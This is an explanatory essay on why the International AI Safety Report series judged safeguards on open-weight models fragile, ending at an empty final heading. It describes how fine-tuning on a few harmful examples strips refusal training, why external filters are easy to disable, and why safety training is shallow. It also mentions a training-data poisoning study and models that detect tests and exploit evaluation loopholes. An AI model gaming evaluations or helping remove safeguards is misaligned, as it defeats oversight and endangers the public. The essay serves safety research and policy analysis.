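# Why the International AI Safety Report judged open-weight safeguards fragile

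## Open weights, safeguards and the report series

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a government-backed synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Successive editions have judged safeguards easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than from closed models, whose weights developers don't release. Open-weight models are heavily used. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight and built in China.

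Safeguards on open-weight models are fragile largely because of what a person receives when they download a model and what the company keeps.

### What weights are and how training sets them

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The computer turns a user's question into numbers, then multiplies and adds its way through the layers, and the weights determine the output. Large models have billions of weights; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. The model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline certain chemistry questions are both stored somewhere in these weights, and the file has no separate line reading "refuse requests about weapons" that someone could point to or delete.

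Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights and repeats one small correction a very large number of times:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(old weights)

Every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The loss, L, measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The gradient, ∇L, has one entry per weight, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and η is the step size. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient entry is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. Developers use more elaborate versions of the same basic rule.

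Pretraining is the first and usually by far the largest round of such corrections. Developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and for a language model the loss measures how poorly it predicted the next piece of text. The 2026 Report, the latest in the series, states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no training in when to withhold it. Given a dangerous question, it continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely.

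Safety training comes after pretraining. Developers may show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. They may also ask people to rate its answers and use the ratings as a reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In adversarial training, they search for prompts that trick the model into misbehaving, then train it to handle those prompts properly. All this needs far less computing power than pretraining, but a good deal of human labour. Safety training uses different data and a different loss from pretraining, but it updates the same weights by the same kind of step.

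Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, and safety training is one use of it. Someone might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or on text in a language that the original data barely covered. Because fine-tuning starts from finished weights, it keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining and can cost far less than pretraining did. Bengio and colleagues give a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, not counting its pretraining. The update rule works the same way whatever the examples teach, so if one set of examples has moved the weights towards refusing, another set can move them back. The access that lets a hospital adapt a model therefore also lets someone else weaken its safety training, and how easily they can do it has to be tested by experiment.

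### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards that are "baked into the model parameters" from external ones, which a company runs alongside the model while people use it.

Refusal training, the most familiar safeguard inside the weights, changes what a model does with its knowledge but probably leaves most of that knowledge in place. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Unlearning is an attempt to remove it through training that suppresses a specific ability, such as knowledge of biological hazards. The 2026 Report cautions that current unlearning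 methods can fail under pressure and can damage abilities they weren't meant to affect.

Developers can also filter harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In principle, this makes it much harder to get harmful answers by tampering with the weights, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject. Tampering with a model that was only trained to refuse can uncover knowledge it already has. Filtering is difficult because training sets are enormous and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and whether a virology paper counts as harmful depends on who is reading it and why.

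Companies place input filters around the model to check a request before the model processes it, and output filters to check the answer before the user sees it. They also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and ban offenders. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Anthropic, which uses automated systems to screen queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut accounts down. Other external safeguards read the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or inspect its internal computations. These monitors are also separate programs from the model, and they work only if whoever runs the model switches them on.

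Neither sort of safeguard is fully reliable, even on closed models. Users write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and one crowd-sourcing effort that Bengio and colleagues cite gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers therefore layer safeguards, which security engineers call defence-in-depth. In a closed service, a prompt that defeats the refusal training still has to get past the output filter, and a user who keeps trying may lose their account.

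Downloading a model removes most of the safeguards around it. With a closed model, the user sends a request to the company's servers, where filters check both the request and the response, and the company can keep a record under the user's account. With a downloaded model, the request never leaves the user's own machine. Any filter is a separate program, and leaving it out takes no particular skill because the model works without it. There is also no account to close, and no company can see how the model is being used.

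Casper and colleagues call external safeguards "trivial" to disable for anyone who holds the model, so they leave output filters out of their survey of safeguards specific to open-weight models. They also think such tools can be very valuable to release alongside the weights, which seems right. A firm that builds a children's tutor on an open model will want the filter. But the filter works only while the person running the model wants it to, so it doesn't protect against the people governments worry about.

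(Casper and Bengio, along with several of their co-authors, worked on the 2026 Report too, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation. On this particular point it hardly matters, since the argument is about how software runs and not about disputed data.)

Developers also lose the power to repair mistakes once they release a model's weights. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of that model, but it could not make anyone use it. A platform can stop many casual users by taking a model down, but this does not remove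 the copies people already have.

Only safeguards built into the weights can protect a released model against a user who wants to remove its safeguards, and that user has the weights and can modify them. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how much modification of the weights a safeguard can withstand.

### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access that developers can give to a model, using a scale adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani. The table below follows that scale and adds a column showing who controls the external safeguards. Its examples of fully open models come from *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026).

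| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Examples | Who controls external safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Developer |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | Developer |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Developer |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune it through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Developer |
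| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Whoever runs the model |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download the training data and code too, under a licence that limits use | BLOOM (BigScience) | Whoever runs the model |
| Fully open | Download, use, change and share everything freely | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2) | Whoever runs the model |

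An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Models at the first four levels are usually called "closed". Anyone can download the weights of models at the other three, so these count as open-weight. Most of the examples date from 2025 or earlier. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases includes later models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

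Closed models are not immune to harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning through an API lets outsiders change how a closed model behaves without holding its weights, and Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used such services. However, the company can inspect the examples a customer submits, refuse the job, and keep running its filters on the resulting model.

People often call all downloadable models "open source", which Hall describes as "an imprecise but evocative shorthand". Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few limits on use. Most released models come without their training data or training code, and some have restrictive licences. Meta's Llama models are the standard example. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running the models, but not the code for training them, and its licence restricts what users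 may do. Model weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code, because people can run and alter them but cannot tell from them how the model came to behave as it does.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source, and whether open source allows any restriction on use. Lambert places NVIDIA's Nemotron models between open-weight and open-source because the company releases much of their training data but not all. The distinction matters little for removing safeguards, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and fine-tune it. It matters more for checking safeguards. If a developer says that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, outsiders can check that claim directly only if the data are public.

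### Where the report series comes from

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where attending countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. According to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the UK Government commissioned the work, and the UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. An Interim Report came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The 2026 Report came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

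In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the report's chair and two lead writers, say they added shorter Key Updates because the field moves too fast for an annual report. The second update, from November 2025, covers risk management and technical safeguards and is the one relevant to open weights.

Independent experts, most of them from universities and research institutes, write the reports. For the 2026 edition, a team of over 30 first sent early drafts to outside specialists on each subject. A consolidated draft then went to senior scientific advisers, to reviewers from industry and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel of people whom governments and international organisations had nominated. The industry reviewers included firms with opposite commercial interests in openness, with Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and Meta and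 Hugging Face on the other. The writers and the chair decide what to change in response to reviewers' comments, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. The reference list marks with an asterisk every work that an AI company published or whose authors are mostly affiliated with one, which helps readers judge how much of the evidence comes from interested parties.

Thirty countries nominated members of the 2025 panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2026 edition lists 29 of those countries, leaving out the United States, whose 2025 nominee came from its Department of Commerce. China has a nominee on both lists. Nominating a member does not commit a government to the findings, and both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of the governments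 that supported them.

The reports do not recommend specific policies. They summarize and assess existing research, and leave governments to decide what to permit. But the 2026 Report comes close to giving advice on open weights when Bengio and colleagues write that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks".

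## What each edition concluded about released weights

The series changed its emphasis on open weights several times in the nearly two years before the advice to evaluate models prior to release. The Interim Report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, had no section on open weights. The 2025 and 2026 Reports each have one, and the Key Update covers the subject in three paragraphs. The table below compares their wording. Marginal risk means the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose.

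| Edition | Removing safeguards | Recalling a release | Marginal risk | Technical remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Users can get round safeguards on models in general "with relative ease" | "no practical way to erase the model from the market" | The risk of deliberate misuse depends on it | Unlearning often fails to be robust |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | "easier to remove for open models" | No "wholesale rollback" | "High-level consensus" that it is the right measure | Several imperfect measures together; robust watermarks "currently infeasible" |
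| Key Update, November 2025 | "Fewer than 100 examples" can reverse unlearning | Not discussed | Not discussed | "Immature", with data filtering more robust |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | "easier to remove" | "irreversible" | "Complex in practice", and small increases add up | Developers have begun to adopt some, but "fundamental limitations" remain |

### From the Interim Report to the 2025 Report

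The Interim Report used "open-source" for any model whose parameters the developer makes available, such as Meta's Llama-3. Later editions call these models "open-weight". The Interim Report said it did not discuss their advantages and disadvantages in detail or assess their overall impact. Its main remarks on open release appear in a list of seven technical factors that make many AI risks worse, under the factor of how fast a model can spread. That factor applies to closed models too. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, so a fault in it could do harm almost everywhere at once.

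Bengio saw open models as different because nobody could take them off the market if they turned out to have faults or dangerous abilities. Openness can help with faults, because more people can look for them, the developer can publish a repaired version, and a customised version may not share the flaw. But it doesn't stop deliberate misuse, because a person who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

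In its general assessment of safeguards, the Interim Report did not distinguish between open and closed models. Users could defeat the safeguards on both, for instance with jailbreaks. Its passage on unlearning set a standard that matters a great deal for open weights, that a model should stay unable to show the unwanted behaviour even after "small amounts of fine-tuning". This is close to a definition of tamper resistance. The report judged that existing methods often fell short of it, but did not connect the point to open release.

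This edition of the International AI Safety Report devotes one sentence to marginal risk, saying that the danger of deliberate misuse depends on what a model adds to available closed models and to other technologies such as internet search. For example, releasing a model adds little risk if a search engine already finds the same information in a minute.

Eight months later, the 2025 Report had a full section on open weights, and Bengio's foreword listed the topic among the additions since the Interim Report. The 2025 Report directly compared open and closed models and concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open ones. Besides removing a model's refusals, people with access to its weights can fine-tune it to be better at a harmful task. A weakness found in an open model may also exist in similar closed ones, so releasing a model can put those at risk too.

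The 2025 Report illustrated the difficulty of recalling released weights with Llama-3.1-405B, one of the strongest open models of the time, which fits on a USB stick, so people could keep sharing it offline. The Report also judged that licences wouldn't do much about this. Some forbid harmful uses, and fear of legal liability may deter some people, but a licence is "no physical barrier to misuse".

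The 2025 Report also recorded agreement, new since the Interim Report, that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. People who agreed on this measure could still disagree about whether a particular release was acceptable. The edition was also not quite consistent about the baseline for marginal risk. The section's summary compares open release with closed models or existing technology, while the list of definitions uses the phrase "a relevant baseline" and gives non-AI technology as the example. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because a model might add a great deal to what a person could do with a search engine and almost nothing to what they could do with a closed chatbot.

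Its technical advice was modest. Developers should use protective measures at every stage, from data collection to after release, because several imperfect measures may together work better than any one of them. They could also release a model in stages and learn from early use. The report ruled out robust watermarking of open models' output for the time being. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text or images as AI-generated, and nobody knew how to give an open model one that its users could not remove. Users can also remove output filters from open models.

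### The Key Update on technical remedies

The Key Update has a narrower subject, technical safeguards and risk management. It does not discuss marginal risk or the recall of released weights, but that omission is not evidence of a change in position. Its wording on remedies is the bluntest in the series. Bengio wrote in a heading that mitigation techniques for open-weight models "remain immature", and repeated the judgement at the end of the passage.

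The main evidence was research showing that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning, which researchers had developed partly to make models resist harmful modification. Another approach suppresses harmful knowledge by altering how a model represents a related concept, such as violence. This can hinder some misuse, but people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo the change.

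The Key Update cited evidence that data filtering, which removes harmful topics from the training data before pretraining, protects open models more robustly. It added that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

The 2025 Report's concern about misuse was largely about what open weights would allow people to do. The Key Update, from November 2025, cites analyses which found that people had already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

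That helps explain the attention to tracing, which earlier editions had treated mostly as a matter of marking a model's output. Developers can put a distinctive pattern into the weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. These methods could help an investigator identify the model behind a harm, even if the model had spread through dark-web forums rather than an ordinary hosting site, but they would not prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 Report that making these patterns survive changes to the model was still an open problem.

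### The argument for testing before release

The 2026 Report sets out the series' fullest argument about open weights. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models.
2. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has released the weights.
3. People can run the model where no company monitors them, which makes misuse "harder to prevent and trace".
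4. Developers should therefore evaluate the risks before release, using the methods they use for closed models and further tests that allow for people removing the protections.

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update to GPT-4o, but a company cannot recall weights it has released, so it has to rely more on testing before release. If people can remove the refusals, a model that refuses every dangerous question in the laboratory may still be dangerous, so the developer also needs to test what the model can do without them.

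The first of these premises is a finding about current methods, and better tamper resistance could change it. The second and third follow from how downloading works, and it is hard to see how research could change them. Even with better tamper resistance, there would be a case for testing before release, because a developer that discovered some other flaw afterwards still couldn't recall the model.

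The weaker part of the argument is its reliance on tests. Bengio and colleagues concede that new capabilities can be unpredictable. The same edition reports that safety testing before release has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The policy for open weights therefore depends heavily on testing that they think is becoming less reliable. A poor test is still better than none when a release can't be undone, but a clean result should count for less than it seems to. They suggest giving outside auditors full access before release, or releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Both might catch problems that a developer's own tests miss, but only before the weights become public.

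The International AI Safety Report says that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It notes that opinion is divided on whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing, or get exemptions, for instance from reporting rules.

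They also qualify the first premise. Many users, they write, "will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards", and their concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. The qualification seems right, since most people who download a model presumably just want it to work, and it matters for estimating how much harm to expect from a release. But lack of incentive is probably better protection than lack of skill, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could never have done it themselves. The Key Update's evidence suggests that modified models are not rare.

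The same reasoning applies to closed models if someone steals their weights. A thief could remove the safeguards just as a downloader could. Closed models are also more capable on average, and a thief would not face the reputational or legal constraints that a company does. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they thought current security might be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

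### Second thoughts on marginal risk and defences

The 2026 Report treats marginal risk more cautiously than the 2025 Report did. Its section on open weights presents marginal risk as "one approach" and does not repeat the claim of a high-level consensus. One difficulty Bengio and colleagues raise is that the effect of a release on later harm depends on context and is hard to estimate. Another is that small increases can accumulate, so a series of releases, each acceptable alone, may together raise the risk substantially.

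Suppose, for example, that each new open model raises some risk by 5 percent above its predecessor's level, and that 5 percent is the most anyone will accept from a single release. Every release passes, but after ten of them the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times its starting level. Nobody approved that total increase of 63 percent.

The wording of the baseline makes this more pressing. The 2025 Report's baseline was alternatives "such as closed models or other technologies". The 2026 Report's is "existing models or other technologies", which would include open models already released. It is unclear whether the change was intended, but if earlier open models count towards the baseline, each release makes the next one look less risky by comparison.

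The 2026 Report gives, in one respect, a more hopeful account of defences than the Key Update of three months earlier. It lists training methods meant to resist harmful modification, filtering of training data, and defences against jailbreaks, and reports that major developers are now adopting such techniques in real releases. It gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI reported that when it fine-tuned versions of these models as an attacker might, they did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

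This is only limited evidence for the defences. It comes from the company itself, as an asterisk in the reference list indicates. The result also concerns how capable the altered models were, and a model could lose all of its refusals and still fall below a capability threshold. The example therefore shows that a developer has used some of these methods and tested for tampering, but not how well the safeguards held.

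Bengio and colleagues claim no more than that, and in the same passage they warn that people can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples and that researchers still find it hard to evaluate how robust a safeguard is. This is consistent with the Key Update, since developers can adopt immature methods. They again favour data filtering most, rating it ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may remove some of a model's useful abilities.

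The 2026 Report is more pessimistic in another respect. The word "immature" suggests that the methods may improve. However, the Report also says, in the chapter's section on technical safeguards, that there are "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models. This suggests a limit that further research will not remove, though the Report does not say where that limit lies. The two views are compatible, because defences could improve without any of them stopping a determined and well-resourced attacker.

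### Whether the editions said "fragile" or "cheap"

The four editions don't use "fragile" or "cheap" to describe safeguards in the passages about removing them from released models. "Fragile" summarizes the editions' judgement, but it goes a little further than their usual phrase, which is that safeguards are easier to remove from an open model than from a closed one. That could be true even if both were quite hard to remove. The Key Update's finding on unlearning comes nearer to fragility in the plain sense. The word fits refusal training and unlearning reasonably well, but it fits data filtering less well, since both of the latest editions considered filtering more robust.

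"Cheap" has less support, because those passages don't say how much removing safeguards costs. The figure they give, the Key Update's count of fewer than 100 examples, is for reversing unlearning. It leaves out the computing power, skill and time needed, which will differ between a small model and a very large one. The $10,000 in the 2026 Report is the cost of fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, not of removing its safeguards.

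The nearest thing to a claim about cost is also in the Key Update, where Bengio wrote that some evidence suggests "the cost of circumventing safeguards is decreasing" relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. His example is a study in which inserting 250 malicious documents into a model's training data was enough to cause undesired outputs in response to particular prompts. That attack takes place during training, before the model is released, so we can learn little from it about the cost of removing safeguards from a finished model.

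Press summaries can shift the meaning in other ways. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026* called open-weight models "particularly susceptible" directly after a sentence on prompt injections, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards. A reader might conclude that open models are easier to fool with a clever prompt. The 2026 Report's main claim is that people can change the model itself and may then not need a clever prompt.

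The 2026 Report still appears to be the latest edition. In *International AI safety report 2026*, a page it updated on 1 June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the report as the second major instalment in the series. A shorter update could still have followed it. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so none of the four editions covers more recent open models such as Kimi K3.

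## Experiments on how fine-tuning weakens safety training

The editions say little about the cost of removing a model's safeguards, but some of the experiments they cite give figures. The central one, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), compared how often two models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. Both are now long out of date, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on the finding that fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

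### Ten harmful examples

Each harmful training example paired a dangerous request with an answer that complied. To test the fine-tuned models, the researchers wrote 330 other requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The rates below are the share of answers that received a 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after |
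|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Everyday instructions, first collection | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Everyday instructions, second collection | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Questions about images | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

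(The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each collection.)

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples weakened its safety training nearly as much as using a hundred, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for it. For Llama-2, training on ten examples took only five updates of the weights. Qi and colleagues contrast these ten examples with the thousands or millions used in safety training. None of the test requests had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had begun to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just repeat ten memorised answers.

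The 2026 Report cites other studies with similar results. Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times larger, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Volkov (2024) reported removing Llama 3's safety training in minutes. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) reported that ten harmless examples could be enough to jailbreak a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

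It is fair to call removing refusal training "cheap", though the dollar figures cover only the fine-tuning itself, not the preparation.

The harm rates need more careful reading than the costs because they measure whether a model gives an answer that breaks the rules, not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. The prohibited uses included political campaigning as well as malware, and a small model from 2023 may agree to explain something dangerous and then explain it badly. An automated grader can also overcount harm by giving high scores to confident answers that contain nothing useful. The researchers compared GPT-4's grades with those of human raters and counted only answers with the highest score. Grading errors seem unlikely to account for a rise from 0.3% to 80%, though they could matter for small changes.

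*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, like the 2026 Report, calls for judging the danger with tests that account for malicious fine-tuning.

Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways nobody asked for. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to write insecure computer code.

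### Harmless data

The results in the lower half of the table are in some ways more surprising, because nobody was trying to weaken the models. Qi and colleagues trained them on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, and every rate rose. The increases were much smaller than with harmful examples, but a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor teenagers could make it refuse fewer harmful requests without noticing.

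Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals in both models. The researchers suspected that developers had given these subjects less attention in safety training, but they could not rule out an imbalance in the pretraining data.

The effect of harmless fine-tuning on safety seems to depend heavily on the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same tasks. Training on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on database queries raised the rate to 15.4% for Llama-2 and 2.8% for Gemma. Training on harmful examples, as someone trying to remove a model's refusals might do, raised it to 88.9% for Llama-2 and 81.6% for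 Gemma.

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on general instructions, on engineering, legal and cybersecurity material, and on two harmful datasets. They then attacked each copy with three kinds of automatically generated jailbreak and recorded how often the attacks succeeded.

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success | Change in percentage points |
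|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | – |
| General instructions | 20.4% | +1.6 |
| Engineering | 20.0% | +1.2 |
| Legal | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| First harmful collection | 42.5% | +23.7 |
| Second harmful collection | 61.7% | +42.9 |

Pandey and colleagues interpret the legal and cybersecurity results as increased vulnerability, but a rise of 2.9 points seems weak evidence for that. Their rates for each attack move in steps of 1.25 points, as they would in a test of 80 prompts, so the rise amounts to about seven extra successes in 240 attempts. Chance could plausibly explain that, but not the effect of the harmful collections, each of which had nearly 5,000 examples.

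They also looked for features of the data that predict the damage, and found that toxic language in the training examples was associated with higher attack success. But there were only six datasets, and two were harmful by design, so the result may show little more than that fine-tuning on harmful data weakens safety training.

The two sets of results do not establish that Llama 3.1 is sturdier than Llama-2, because the experiments differed. Pandey and colleagues used adversarial prompts, which already worked on the original model nearly a fifth of the time, whereas the 2023 study used plain requests. They also fine-tuned on small specialist datasets and stopped training once the error reached a set level. The results suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

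The original model scored 68.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and the copy with the highest attack success scored 66.5%. Removing a model's refusals in this way therefore reduces its general ability very little.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

One explanation for why ten fine-tuning examples can undo safety training on thousands is that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge and abilities largely in place. This is hard to check in a large language model because nobody knows exactly what it can do or where in its weights a given ability sits. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues therefore used very small models whose abilities they had chosen.

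In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count how often a letter, say "a", appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore take a shortcut by still counting "a" and adding one.

The evidence suggests the model took the shortcut. A simple program could still read the number of "a"s from the model's internal signals, and when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of the model's units, it went back to counting "a"s. They call the thin layer of change a "wrapper" around the old ability. Fine-tuning tends to produce a wrapper, but with larger update steps it sometimes disturbed the old ability too.

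They then tried something closer to safety training, with small language models that write children's stories. They trained these models to stop writing plot twists and afterwards trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they taught twists to a model that had never seen one in pretraining. One of the suppressed models and the comparison model both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 rounds of training the figures were 56% and 31%, and after 300 rounds they were 69% and 44%. The suppressed model seems to have been recovering an ability, while the other had to learn it. (The comparison model did catch up by 3,000 rounds.)

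These models were tiny, and plot twists are very different from refusals to discuss nerve agents. Still, the result is consistent with how fine-tuning weakened safety training in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also fits the later editions' preference for filtering training data, which leaves no hidden capability for fine-tuning to recover.

### The first few words of an answer

The second explanation concerns where in an answer safety training has its effect. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore a product:

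P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model without safety training has a 0.8 probability of starting to comply with a harmful request and, once it has started, a 0.9 probability of continuing harmfully. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.72. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of a harmful answer falls to 0.0009 and the model looks almost perfectly safe. But anything that restores the first probability brings the harmful answers back.

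Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that real safety training works largely like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Refusal openings also reduced harmful answers from Llama-2's base model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, when the researchers made it begin with a refusal.

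To see how deep the training went, they compared each safety-trained model with its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

Dₖ = Σ pₖ(v) × log [pₖ(v) / qₖ(v)]

Here pₖ(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at position k, qₖ(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two models agree completely, Dₖ is zero. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, Dₖ was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, where the safety-trained model made much the same predictions as the base model, which had no safety training.

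This is unsurprising given how developers train refusals. People who write example answers for training don't start a harmful explanation and then break off to refuse, so the model never sees that pattern. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for its own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it gets almost no feedback on what it would write if it didn't start by refusing.

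Shallowness would also explain why the damage happens so quickly. In fine-tuning, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. An opening token with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the early tokens did have the largest losses and gradients, so training changed the model's openings most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

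They tested the idea by repeating the training with a constraint that kept the first few tokens close to the original model's. With the constraint, Llama-2's rate after harmful fine-tuning fell from 88.9% to 4.6%. This is better evidence than the token-by-token measurements alone, because it shows that protecting the opening protects most of the safety training. The constraint would do little to protect released weights, though, because whoever fine-tunes them would have to agree to use it.

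This explanation is probably incomplete. When the same researchers trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer, harmless fine-tuning weakened its safety behaviour less, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) treats erosion by harmless data as an accepted finding and lists several other possible causes. For example, safety behaviour may depend on a small share of the weights, or a model may revert towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than safety training. Several of these causes could be true at once, and the wrapper found in the toy models is compatible with all of them.

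More recent work suggests that shallowness results from particular training methods and that developers could reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar measurement of how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, using three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a method that introduces training material in stages. The greater depth is encouraging, but this measurement does not show how much deliberate fine-tuning the deeper training would survive.

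### Closed models that offer fine-tuning

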